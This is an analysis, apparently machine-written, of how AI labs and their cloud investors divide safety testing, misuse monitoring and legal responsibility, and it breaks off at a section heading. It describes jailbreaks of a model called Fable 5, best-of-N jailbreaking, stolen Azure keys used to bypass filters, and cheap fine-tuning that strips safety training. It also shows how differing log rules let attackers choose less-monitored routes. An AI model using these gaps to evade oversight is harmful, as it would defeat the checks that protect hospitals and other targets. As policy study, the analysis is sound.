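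Money on this scale can affect safety even if no investor asks Anthropic to release a model early. A model that Anthropic holds back earns nothing, and Google can tie part of its funding to revenue targets, so Anthropic's managers can work out for themselves what a delay would cost. The investors' commercial influence therefore probably favours releasing models, while their only formal way to argue for caution is to offer advice.

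### Google as investor and rival

Google is better placed than Amazon to check Claude. Its subsidiary Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models, which compete directly with Claude, and has a large safety staff. That staff could repeat Anthropic's hardest tests and recognise a weak result.

For the same reasons, Anthropic has good cause to keep its detailed test results from Amazon and Google. FTC staff warned that cloud companies might use this kind of information from their partner labs to build competing products. That concern is a reason to limit what a lab tells its investor, even though seeing more would help the investor give a second opinion on safety.

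A right to block releases would be even worse, because Google could delay a Claude model that threatened Gemini and say it was being careful, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise. Microsoft and OpenAI could share a board more easily in 2021, when Microsoft had no comparable models of its own and needed OpenAI's for its products.

Google can also influence Anthropic's safety policy as a competitor. If Anthropic develops a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risks, it promises to match their overall level of safety or delay its own model until it can. Google would presumably be one of those competitors, so stronger safeguards on Gemini could force Anthropic to improve its own. Google's shares don't give it that power. The commitment would not apply, however, if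 even one competitor with such a model couldn't show it had contained the risks.

Either investor could also apply its own models' safety rules to Claude before offering it on its cloud. That would give its customers a second check.

### The restricted release of Mythos

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic limited a release without being ordered to. It gave Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected partners (Harvey, 2026, *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*). The first version was called Claude Mythos Preview.

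Google was among the American companies that received Mythos 5, a later version, under a programme called Project Glasswing, according to Noqta (2026). Microsoft and Nvidia also took part. The programme was meant to help these companies find and fix software weaknesses before attackers could use similar AI models to exploit them.

Google's engineers therefore had a chance to see what Mythos could do, and might have told Anthropic if something alarmed them. But they were using the model to examine software, not to judge whether it was safe to release. Anthropic had already decided that when it chose who would get access.

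The arrangement also gave the selected companies an advantage, since they could strengthen their products with a tool that smaller competitors lacked. This is a reasonable tradeoff if the arrangement makes widely used software safer, but it means a partner may have commercial reasons to prefer a limited release, just as it may have reasons to prefer a fast one.

### Amazon and the suspension of Fable 5

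Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was the first Mythos-class model available to ordinary customers, and Anthropic said it had robust safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Amazon's researchers tested it and found what they called a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. They wrote that the jailbreak let users obtain information that could help in a cyberattack. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

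On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he spoke to Bessent the same day. This account comes from two people familiar with Amazon, who had some reason to make the escalation sound unplanned. Jassy may not have been the only one to raise the issue, as GeekWire describes him as "among the tech leaders" who reportedly raised security concerns about Anthropic's models with the administration.

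The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. The directive ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who worked at Anthropic. Anthropic could not check every user's citizenship, so it switched off both models for everybody, although the government had not explicitly ordered that.

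The two sides disagree about whether the order was necessary. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said that Amodei had refused to cooperate and that officials issued the order reluctantly. An earlier report by Fortune (2026) cites officials who said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic describes conversations that took place after the company heard that the restrictions were coming. Both accounts may be accurate if they describe different calls.

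Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was fairly simple, worked on other companies' models too, and did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* quotes the company saying that people who defend computer systems use the same ability every day. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's research report and told Axios that the government's reaction "seems way out of line" with it. She works for neither Amazon nor the government, but Anthropic had chosen to show her the report.

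The argument seems to have been partly about what the safeguards were for. Finding a weakness in a program is the first step both in repairing it and in attacking it. If Anthropic meant Fable 5 to answer requests to find weaknesses, the safeguards worked as designed and Amazon was objecting to the design, but if Anthropic meant to block them, Amazon found a failure. Other models could do the same, which is a good argument against withdrawing only Fable 5, because an attacker could have used another model. But it is a weak defence of the safeguards, since Anthropic had presented them as a reason to trust Fable 5.

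Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on its own platforms on 1 July, after about 18 days. Under an agreement with the government, Anthropic began sending some cybersecurity questions to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of letting Fable 5 answer them. The agreement ended the dispute but did not settle who had been right about the original safeguards.

### What happened on the two clouds

Anthropic decided to withdraw Fable 5 in response to the government's order. Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive* reports that the company said it had to remove both models for all customers. Older Claude models continued to run on Bedrock and Vertex AI, according to devtake.

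It is less clear who carried out the withdrawal for customers who reached Claude through another company. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check whether any of their software suppliers could still send requests to a suspended model, and to block or redirect those requests if necessary. Its lawyers evidently thought a decision at Anthropic might not take effect everywhere immediately. Access may also have returned unevenly, since the announcement for 1 July covered platforms that Anthropic controlled.

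The order was awkward inside Anthropic because, as Axios points out, many of its employees were born abroad and needed the models for their work. Some of them may have been best able to fix the weakness Amazon had found.

### What Amazon's warning achieved

Amazon's researchers acted as a second check on Anthropic's model. They tested it, found something they considered dangerous and told Anthropic. This must have been hard to report, because Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic by then and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Amazon also earned money from selling Claude. It has competing models, but hurting Anthropic to promote them would have been expensive.

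But Amazon did not need its rights as an investor to do this. A university laboratory or a customer with skilled engineers could have found the same jailbreak and reported it to Anthropic. Few of them could have spoken to the treasury secretary by phone the same day, and Jassy probably could more because he heads a very large company than because Amazon owns shares in Anthropic.

Amazon could have taken milder steps, such as refusing to offer Fable 5 on Bedrock or using its consultation rights to press Anthropic's management for changes. But refusing to sell the model would have protected only Amazon's customers, and Anthropic could have ignored the advice. Only the government could restrict the model through every channel at once, so Amazon had good reason to tell officials if it believed the danger was serious and urgent.

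The timing is easier to criticise. Security researchers usually give a developer time to fix a weakness before telling others. If Amazon found the jailbreak after the launch, Anthropic had two days at most before Jassy mentioned it to the White House. After that, Amazon could no longer control what happened. Officials could treat a disagreement between engineers as a threat to national security, and they could have had other motives. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on how its models could be used, though Fortune reports that Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the order.

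### Independence and the missing second check

In a 2024 statement about Google's investment, Anthropic told the East Anglian Daily Times and other newspapers that it was "an independent company". The evidence on its release decisions mostly supports this. Its investors have no known way to make it release a model early or withhold one, and the case of Fable 5 suggests that even a direct warning from Amazon did not persuade Anthropic to withdraw a model.

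This independence has advantages. Microsoft was able to test GPT-4 on the public in India before the joint board had reviewed the model, partly because Microsoft was both a reviewer and an impatient customer. Anthropic has avoided giving any investor both roles in its release decisions. It also doesn't have to worry that a competitor will use a safety review to slow it down.

However, a company can be independent of its investors and still be the one evaluating its own models. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic found that some of its tests had not used basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or having it try a task many times and counting the best answer. Without these techniques, testers may underestimate how dangerous a model is. Anthropic judged the risk to be low and, to its credit, published the mistake, but a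 second team might have caught it before Anthropic relied on the results.

That team does not have to come from an investor. Government institutes and independent testers have no shares to protect, and Anthropic's rules for external reviewers rightly favor reviewers like them. But those rules rarely require a review, and almost never before a launch. Investors are useful because they sell the model to their own customers, so they have something to lose if it goes wrong, and they can pay for people to test it.

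Amazon could test each major Claude model for a week or two before launch and send its findings to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and the Long-Term Benefit Trust at the same time. Amazon would have no veto, and its testers would have to keep the results from the team that builds Nova. With this arrangement, Anthropic might still have released Fable 5 unchanged, but its trustees would have known about the objection, and the two companies could have argued over the jailbreak before anyone else was using the model. Google would find it harder to promise the same secrecy, because its best testers work for the subsidiary that builds Gemini.

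## Who watches for misuse when a model is sold through a partner's cloud

Tests before a launch cannot show who will use a model afterwards. Suppose someone wants to break into a hospital's computers and asks a model to write an exploit, a program that uses a weakness in other software. That person could go to OpenAI or Anthropic directly, use an OpenAI model on Microsoft's Azure, or use Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI (now called the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform). The route may determine which company filters the request, keeps a copy of it and decides whether to close the account.

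### What blocks the request

Refusals that a lab trains into a model's weights work wherever the model is sold. Microsoft tells Azure customers that they are "running the same models as OpenAI", so an OpenAI model on Azure should refuse much the same requests as on OpenAI's own service.

Filters outside the weights matter more for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, which only approved partners can use, but with extra safeguards for cyberattacks and biology. A cloud that sold Fable without those safeguards would in effect be selling Mythos. Anthropic checks requests as they arrive with filters it calls real-time classifiers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says these classifiers apply to all traffic, even from customers whose data nobody stores.

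Anthropic lets people use Fable 5.1 to find weaknesses in software but not to develop exploits for them. The classifiers should therefore block the request in the example, but they might allow a request to look for weaknesses in the hospital's software.

On Azure, Microsoft's filters would check the request, and perhaps OpenAI's would too. If it gets past them all, or if the attacker keeps trying, someone has to notice the misuse afterwards, and who can do that depends on who has the records.

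### OpenAI's models on its own service and on Azure

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs can include prompts, answers and classifier results, so OpenAI can check what else the same account asked for.

Microsoft promises Azure customers that OpenAI cannot see their prompts or answers. Microsoft's software scans for signs of repeated abuse and, when it finds them, may select a sample of the customer's traffic for review. AI models normally review the sample first. If human review is needed, a Microsoft employee must get a manager's approval and can open only material that the system has flagged or that forms part of a suspicious pattern. For Azure services in the European Economic Area, those employees must be based there.

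Microsoft does not state in its privacy terms how long it keeps this material. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a Microsoft employee told a customer that the company keeps it for up to 30 days (Singh, 2025). Microsoft published the privacy terms before it began selling GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model with a critical cyber rating, and may since have added stricter rules for that model.

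Microsoft's promise applies to models that it runs itself. Since July 2026, OpenAI has been able to run some of the models in Microsoft's Copilot assistants on Microsoft's behalf, according to ChangePilot, a consultancy. OpenAI then handles some customer data under Microsoft's contracts, which do not necessarily allow it to search the data for misuse.

When Claude is sold through Azure, Anthropic runs it on infrastructure Anthropic manages and processes the prompts itself, according to Microsoft documentation cited in an answer on the company's help forum, Microsoft Q&A. Microsoft handles identity checks and billing. A customer who switches from an OpenAI model to Claude in the same Azure catalogue may therefore also switch from Microsoft's misuse monitoring to Anthropic's.

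### Claude on Anthropic's service and on Bedrock

Since June 2026, Anthropic has required that prompts and answers for its "covered models", the Fable and Mythos families, be stored for 30 days. The rule applies on every platform. On Anthropic's own service, no employee can read the stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

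For earlier models on Bedrock, customers' data stayed within Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and the model's developer never saw it. When Fable 5 launched, AWS required customers to let it share their data with Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic would keep the data for 30 days and that people at the company might read it.

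Customers objected. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its role as "the neutral place between companies and model providers". A German user called the rule a deal breaker. Another user handled health records that were covered by a legal agreement with AWS, but had no such agreement with Anthropic.

According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS no longer sends customer content to model developers, even if a customer has left the old sharing setting on. It keeps Fable prompts and answers in its own systems for up to 30 days. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that automated tools examine all of this traffic and that AWS staff may read what a classifier flags.

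Anthropic still requires human review for access to Fable, but on Bedrock, Amazon's employees now do the reviewing. So after the launch, Anthropic relies on Amazon, its investor, to notice what customers do with the model.

None of this applies to older Claude models on Bedrock. AWS stores nothing that customers send to Claude Opus 4.8, whatever settings they choose. If the hospital's attacker uses that model, a filter may block the request, but no one can study the text afterward. The June 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, since revised, described how AWS could still detect patterns by recording the classifiers' results without the text that triggered them. Such a record could show that an account had set off the cyberattack filter forty times in a day, but without the text it would be hard to tell whether the user was a criminal or a security teacher.

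### Claude on Google's cloud

Google Cloud also logs every Fable and Mythos prompt and answer, and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. Automated tools search the logs, and authorised Google employees may read flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain. Google can suspend customers who ignore the request or whose abuse is severe or repeated.

Customers accept these conditions separately for each project by agreeing to Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*. The addendum allows Google to store the data outside the customer's account. It also requires resellers of these models to impose equivalent terms on certain of their customers, which should make it harder to avoid monitoring by buying through a reseller.

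Google and Anthropic seem to disagree about where the data goes. Google says that customers must let it share their Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, and that both it and model developers use automated tools on the logs. Anthropic says that the stored data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be right if Anthropic's tools run inside Google's systems. But Google's statement about sharing mentions only the June models, not Fable 5.1 or 5.2, so it may be left over from the rule that AWS has since dropped. A customer who read both companies' pages could reasonably be unsure whether Anthropic sees its prompts.

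Google's stricter monitoring doesn't apply to most uses of other Claude models. Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* recommends that customers keep at least the last 30 days of their own logs. Google Cloud also advises them to turn on logging, which is off by default, so that they can track misuse by their users.

The table assumes default settings and, for Claude, a Fable model.

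| Route | Filters | Prompts kept | Who can read them | Who can suspend the customer | What the lab learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | OpenAI's | Up to 30 days, sometimes longer | OpenAI | OpenAI | Has the logs |
| OpenAI model on Azure | Microsoft's, perhaps also OpenAI's | Up to 30 days, according to Singh | Microsoft staff, if flagged or part of a suspicious pattern | Microsoft | No access to prompts, alerts unknown |
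| Anthropic's own service | Anthropic's | At least 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers, if flagged | Anthropic | Has the logs |
| Claude on Bedrock | Anthropic's, plus AWS's abuse detection | Up to 30 days, within AWS | AWS staff, if flagged | AWS | No access to prompts, alerts unknown |
| Claude on Google's cloud | Anthropic's, plus Google's abuse detection | Up to 30 days, within Google's cloud | Google staff, if flagged | Google | Unclear, because Google and Anthropic differ |

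Anthropic may also be able to block a customer on the two clouds, since it says its enforcement systems apply to all traffic. It does not explain how this works when another company runs the service. AWS says model developers cannot access the accounts in which it runs their models, so Anthropic would probably have to ask AWS to block the customer.

### Privacy and misuse across many accounts

Anthropic justifies storing prompts by arguing that some attacks can't be detected from a single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker tries hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. Spying and extortion campaigns can be harder to recognise, because one account might ask how a hospital's backup software works while another asks for help with a polite but firm letter demanding payment.

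Storing the data on one cloud solves only part of this problem. If an attacker divides 300 attempts equally between Anthropic's service, Bedrock and Google's cloud, each company logs only 100. Amazon can connect accounts on Bedrock but cannot see the attempts made elsewhere. Anthropic could connect all 300 only if both clouds gave it enough information.

The customers' objections are still reasonable. A law firm cannot casually send its clients' secrets to another company, and each extra copy of a hospital's data gives thieves another chance to steal it. Keeping the logs with the cloud provider avoids some of that risk, because the customer usually trusts the provider with other data already. The provider may also know things that the lab doesn't, such as whether the same customer has rented servers to attack other people's computers.

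A cloud provider has a harder time recognising a new kind of attack on a model it did not build. Amazon has researchers who can do this, as they showed with Fable 5 in June. But if Amazon's reviewers find a new jailbreak in a customer's traffic, Anthropic needs to understand it to train the model against it. The reviewers could protect the customer by describing the technique or reproducing it with invented prompts, but someone at Amazon would have to do that extra work.

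Anthropic's proposed compromise is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud account, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen passwords. Alerts go to the customer's staff, who decide what to do, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says more than 100 companies helped design the safeguards. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

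Alerting the customer should work well when a thief has stolen a bank's credentials, because the bank wants to know and can cancel them at once. It offers much less protection if the customer is the attacker, or if the employee who receives the alert is involved. Anthropic reduces that danger by limiting the programme to eligible customers. It has not said whether its software will be able to link suspicious activity at two customers when each controls its own logs.

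In the meantime, AWS lets eligible customers use Fable without having their prompts stored until 31 December 2026. Anthropic had argued that effective detection requires storing data for a meaningful period, so it is accepting weaker detection for some months to keep these customers. These customers are probably among the least likely to plan an attack, but they are attractive targets for credential thieves. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still apply, and it can withdraw a customer's exemption after misuse.

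### Customers who can turn checks off

Every Azure customer can adjust how strict Microsoft's filters are, but a customer needs Microsoft's approval to turn them off partly or completely. Only customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme can get that approval. A security company might need the filters off because they keep blocking its legitimate work. Microsoft warns that turning off abuse monitoring may be harder for some advanced models, but does not name them.

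Approved customers can also have Microsoft stop storing their prompts and stop human review. Automated checks may continue as each request arrives. If they detect severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. Microsoft acknowledges that detection "may be less accurate" without human review, and staff have little evidence for correcting mistakes if the prompts weren't stored.

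OpenAI offers similar exemptions on its own service, and customers who get one become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's rules. Companies that want OpenAI to store their data outside the United States must first get approval for one of its alternatives to ordinary abuse monitoring. A European company that has no objection to the usual logs may therefore end up with lighter monitoring because of where it wants its data stored.

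OpenAI can withdraw a customer's exemption for a particular model, after written notice, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It may then store and read what its classifiers flag. It also keeps suspected child sexual abuse images for manual review, even when the customer has an exemption. Written notice spares honest customers a surprise but also gives dishonest ones a chance to stop or move elsewhere.

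Labs keep some control over which customers can use their models on another company's cloud without having their prompts stored. Customers need OpenAI's approval to use its flagship models this way on Google's cloud, and an exemption on OpenAI's own service doesn't count, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. OpenAI can therefore have a say in these exemptions even where it has no right to read the logs. AWS also decides such requests together with the model's developer.

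### Uneven rules for the same model

Google applies its stricter monitoring to Astra and OpenAI's other flagship models, so it logs all their prompts and answers by default. AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags and searches it with automated tools. AWS mentions human review for Fable but not for OpenAI's models. An attack that no classifier recognises would leave a record on Google's cloud but probably not on AWS, even with the same model.

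AWS may have good reasons for treating Astra and Fable differently. OpenAI may have asked for less storage than Anthropic did, or AWS may trust the classifiers for OpenAI's models more. But a careful attacker can read the public terms and choose the route with the fewest records.

Google is also more lenient with its own model. For the "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon, it keeps the logs inside the customer's environment and bars its staff from reading them if the customer has a negotiated master agreement. It makes no such general exception for Claude or OpenAI's flagship models. The difference might reflect the labs' demands rather than Google's view of the danger.

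All these rules apply to the account holder, who may not be the person making the request. If a bank's chatbot sends a thousand customers' questions through one Bedrock account, AWS may not know which customer asked for an exploit. AWS sends its questions about possible misuse to the email address on the account and can suspend the bank's access if nobody answers. Only the bank can block the user responsible, so it needs its own logs and someone to read that inbox.

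### State-linked hackers and stolen Azure keys

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's services. The groups mostly wanted ordinary help with research, translation and programming. OpenAI closed the accounts it had identified. Writing for an AI summit in Seoul, it later listed the joint disclosure among its safety practices and said it had shared its findings "so that others can better safeguard against similar risks" (OpenAI, 2024).

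Microsoft's security researchers already tracked the groups, and OpenAI could see what the groups' accounts had asked its models. Because the accounts were with OpenAI, Microsoft did not have to reveal its Azure customers' prompts. The case is good evidence that an investor and its lab can investigate together, but much weaker evidence that Microsoft routinely tells OpenAI about misuse on Azure.

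In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, accusing them of using keys stolen from its customers to reach its Azure OpenAI service, bypassing the safeguards and selling access to others. Some buyers made sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft said it had discovered the scheme itself in July 2024. It cancelled the stolen access and seized a website with the court's permission. In February 2025, it named four of the defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

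The stolen keys made the requests look as if they came from paying customers. Microsoft was in the best position to notice the misuse because it knew those customers, and it could stop the misuse by replacing their keys. Closing accounts at OpenAI would not have helped.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some recent attempts to misuse AI models also involved credentials stolen from business customers. It did not name the services, so it is unclear from the report whether the thieves used Claude through Bedrock or Google's cloud.

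### What the clouds tell the labs

Microsoft and AWS promise not to give customers' prompts to the labs, but they could still alert a lab to misuse without sharing any prompts. For example, Microsoft could tell OpenAI that it had suspended an account for trying to write exploits, and describe the method the customer used. OpenAI could then look for the same method on its own service.

The public terms do not make clear whether cloud providers tell model developers about the misuse they detect. In June 2026, AWS said it might share its classifiers' results with model developers, but it had removed that sentence by November. AWS may have stopped sharing the results, or it may only have shortened its explanation. Google says model developers use automated tools on the logs for the most advanced models, which would let them learn of some misuse without waiting for Google to report it. Microsoft's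 privacy terms rule out giving OpenAI the prompts but do not mention misuse alerts.

The three clouds' terms give no figures for how many alerts the clouds send to labs, how quickly they send them, or how often labs act on them. The terms also do not require Microsoft, Amazon or Google to tell a lab when they suspend a user of its model, so someone who loses an Azure account for trying to attack a hospital may be able to open an OpenAI account the same day.

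## Where responsibility can fall between the companies

If OpenAI opens an account for someone Microsoft has just suspended for misuse, neither company has broken a published rule. No one is responsible for passing on the warning. This is a responsibility gap, meaning a safety task that no company has both the duty and the means to carry out.

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) trace such gaps to a split between knowledge and control. (Microsoft helped fund the research.) A developer knows its model's weaknesses but not what customers will do with it. The company that builds a product on the model knows how it will be used but may never hear about the weaknesses. Commercial secrecy can stop the companies from sharing this information. Sometimes nobody has it, because the danger appears only when one company's model is combined with another's software.

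### Four kinds of gap

The company with evidence of a safety problem may be unable to stop the release. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5, but Amazon had no known right to make Anthropic withdraw the model, and withdrawing it ultimately took a government order. OpenAI was in a similar position if it did advise Microsoft against the India test, since Microsoft could run GPT-4 on its own servers.

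A company may also be able to stop a sale but lack the evidence to judge whether it should. Microsoft could have kept GPT-6 Astra off Foundry and had the means to test the model, but it published no tests of its own.

Each company's safety framework may leave out the other's models. Microsoft's mostly covers models that Microsoft trains, and Anthropic's covers Anthropic's. An OpenAI or Anthropic model is still covered by its developer's framework wherever a customer buys it. But both companies' frameworks can miss the version a customer uses, such as an OpenAI model with Azure's filters turned down or one the customer has fine-tuned slightly. OpenAI may not have tested that version, and Microsoft's rules probably don't require weapons or cyber tests of it.

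Finally, each company may expect the other to act. Microsoft and OpenAI made this more likely in 2023 when they gave the UK government two accounts to be read together, with no list of who did what. This gap is the hardest to prove because inaction leaves few records, and no known case clearly fits. Microsoft went ahead in India without waiting for anyone, and Amazon reported the Fable 5 jailbreak promptly.

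### Many hands and the cheapest preventer

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, described a version of this difficulty in a 1980 article about public officials and called it the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a government's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Blaming the leaders is often unfair because they may not control what their staff do, and blaming the whole organisation lets everyone in it off lightly. Thompson preferred to ask whether each official's act or failure to act contributed to the outcome, and whether that official was ignorant or under compulsion. Ignorance is a poor excuse if the official ought to have known.

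That last point applies well to companies. If Microsoft sells a dangerous model without testing it, it can truthfully say it didn't know about the danger, but it could have found out. OpenAI has a better excuse for missing an attack on Azure, because Microsoft's privacy terms prevent OpenAI from seeing the customer's prompts.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi focused more on preventing accidents than on assigning blame. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that the law should usually place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent the accident whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

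Suppose a weakness in an OpenAI model will cause $10 million of damage to Azure's customers. OpenAI could remove the weakness by retraining the model for $2 million, or Microsoft could block attacks that exploit it with a $200,000 filter. Microsoft can prevent the damage for less, so it should be liable. But if fourteen other services also sell the model and each needs its own filter, the fifteen filters would cost $3 million, and retraining would be cheaper. OpenAI's move from one exclusive cloud partner to several therefore strengthens the case for making the lab responsible for faults in the model itself.

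The rule works less well if the company that can prevent the harm most cheaply doesn't know about the danger. Microsoft cannot build a $200,000 filter against an attack that only OpenAI has discovered, and OpenAI has less reason to disclose the attack if Microsoft alone will pay for the damage. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff addressed part of this problem in 1972 by proposing to place liability on the party best able to compare the costs of accidents and precautions and act on the result. For many AI risks, no single company meets that standard. A contract could require OpenAI to share what it knows, and sending a description of the attack would cost almost nothing.

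### Who counts as the provider in Europe

The EU AI Act tries to prevent gaps in responsibility by giving each company a role. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes three of these roles. A model provider supplies the underlying model, a system provider supplies the product built on it, and a deployer uses that product. Most of the rules that matter for OpenAI and Anthropic concern general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task.

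Under the Act, a model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name or trademark. OpenAI is therefore the provider of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic is the provider of Claude, even when the customer pays Microsoft or Amazon. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 support this reading with the example of a developer that remains the provider after uploading its model to someone else's online repository. The comparison is close but not perfect, because a cloud company that also runs the model and bills for it does more than host a file.

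Microsoft divides responsibility in much the same way. It calls itself an "AI system provider" and refers to "third-party models" on Foundry. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models there, while Anthropic runs Claude, and InfoQ (2026) reports that this makes OpenAI's models much easier for German companies to approve. Who runs a model matters for data protection, but running a model on its own servers does not by itself make Microsoft the model's provider.

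| What the companies do | Provider of the model | Provider of the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft sells access to an unchanged OpenAI model | OpenAI | Whoever builds a system on it |
| Microsoft builds a Copilot assistant on an OpenAI model | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| Amazon sells Claude, and a bank builds an assistant under the bank's name | Anthropic | The bank |
| Microsoft retrains an OpenAI model heavily and sells the result | OpenAI for the original, Microsoft for its changes | Whoever builds a system on it |

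Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. Microsoft uses the same threshold in its own framework, presumably adopted from the Commission.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that they could undo much of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it on ten examples for less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on that scale uses far less than a third of the original computing, so the person who did it would not become the provider under this rule. OpenAI would remain the provider, even though someone else had removed the safeguards. If the fine-tuning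 happened on Azure, Microsoft would be better placed than OpenAI to notice it.

### What Articles 25, 53 and 55 require

Article 25 shifts responsibility between companies, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as those that decide who gets a job or a loan. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or puts a system meant for something else to a high-risk use. A bank that started using a general AI office assistant to score loan applicants would take on the provider's duties.

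The original provider of the assistant would then have to cooperate with the bank and supply information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Companies that supply tools, services or components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider on what help they will give. These suppliers could include Anthropic for the model and Amazon for the cloud service. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring companies to set out who does what. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, and that many AI agents won't count as high-risk at all.

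Articles 53 and 55 apply to general-purpose models themselves. Under Article 53, OpenAI must keep technical documents on how it trained and tested a model and give them to the authorities on request. It must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. It must also give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do.

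That last duty helps Microsoft when it builds a Copilot assistant, but the information the Act requires OpenAI to hand over is mostly practical, such as the model's acceptable uses, its design, the format of its inputs and how to connect it to other software. For the most powerful models, detailed evaluation results go in the documents for the authorities. A regulator can therefore demand safety evidence that the Act gives Microsoft no clear right to see, even though Microsoft must decide whether to sell the model.

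Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must test the model, including with adversarial attacks, and assess and reduce the serious risks it could pose across the EU. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the physical machines it runs on from intruders.

OpenAI can do most of the testing alone, but it cannot secure a model on Azure alone, because the machines belong to Microsoft. If thieves copied the weights from an Azure data centre, OpenAI would have had the duty under Article 55 to prevent the theft, but Microsoft would have had the cameras, access logs and guards. OpenAI can close that gap only by contract. Incident reporting has the same problem, because OpenAI cannot report an attack that only Microsoft has seen. Under the EU's voluntary code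 of practice for general-purpose models, developers should make it easy for downstream companies to report incidents to them, but the code does not guarantee that those companies will.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that disclosure by providers is enough to solve the problem of many hands. They think AI agents make the problem worse, because an agent's behaviour depends on the tools, instructions and data it receives after the model provider has finished testing. National authorities and the EU's AI Office also share enforcement, so a case about a Copilot agent built on an OpenAI model could involve one regulator for the agent and another for the model.

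### California, New York and Illinois

California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A company does not become a frontier developer just by reselling such a model or owning shares in its developer.

The law almost certainly applies to Google, which has trained large models of its own, and it may also apply to Microsoft and Amazon because of their in-house models. But the main duties for each model fall on the company that developed it, so Google must publish a safety framework for Gemini and Anthropic must publish one for Claude. Selling Claude doesn't by itself require Google to cover it in Google's own framework.

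SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident involving one of its models to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If Amazon discovers an incident involving an Anthropic model on Bedrock, Anthropic's 15 days presumably start only when Anthropic finds out. Amazon may have good reasons to tell Anthropic at once, but SB 53 doesn't require a pure reseller to do so.

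New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it after its passage to bring it closer to California's law, so its duties also fall mainly on large developers that train frontier models. These developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident. A shorter deadline helps when the developer sees the incident itself, but it doesn't limit how long a cloud provider can take to tell the developer about one.

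In Illinois, or any other state that regulates these models, whether the law covers resellers also depends on how it defines "developer". A definition limited to companies that train a model would exclude a pure reseller, while one based on offering a model to the public could also include Microsoft and Amazon. A state could require resellers only to preserve evidence and pass on what they learn about serious incidents, without making them repeat every weapons test.

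### The case over Suzanne Adams

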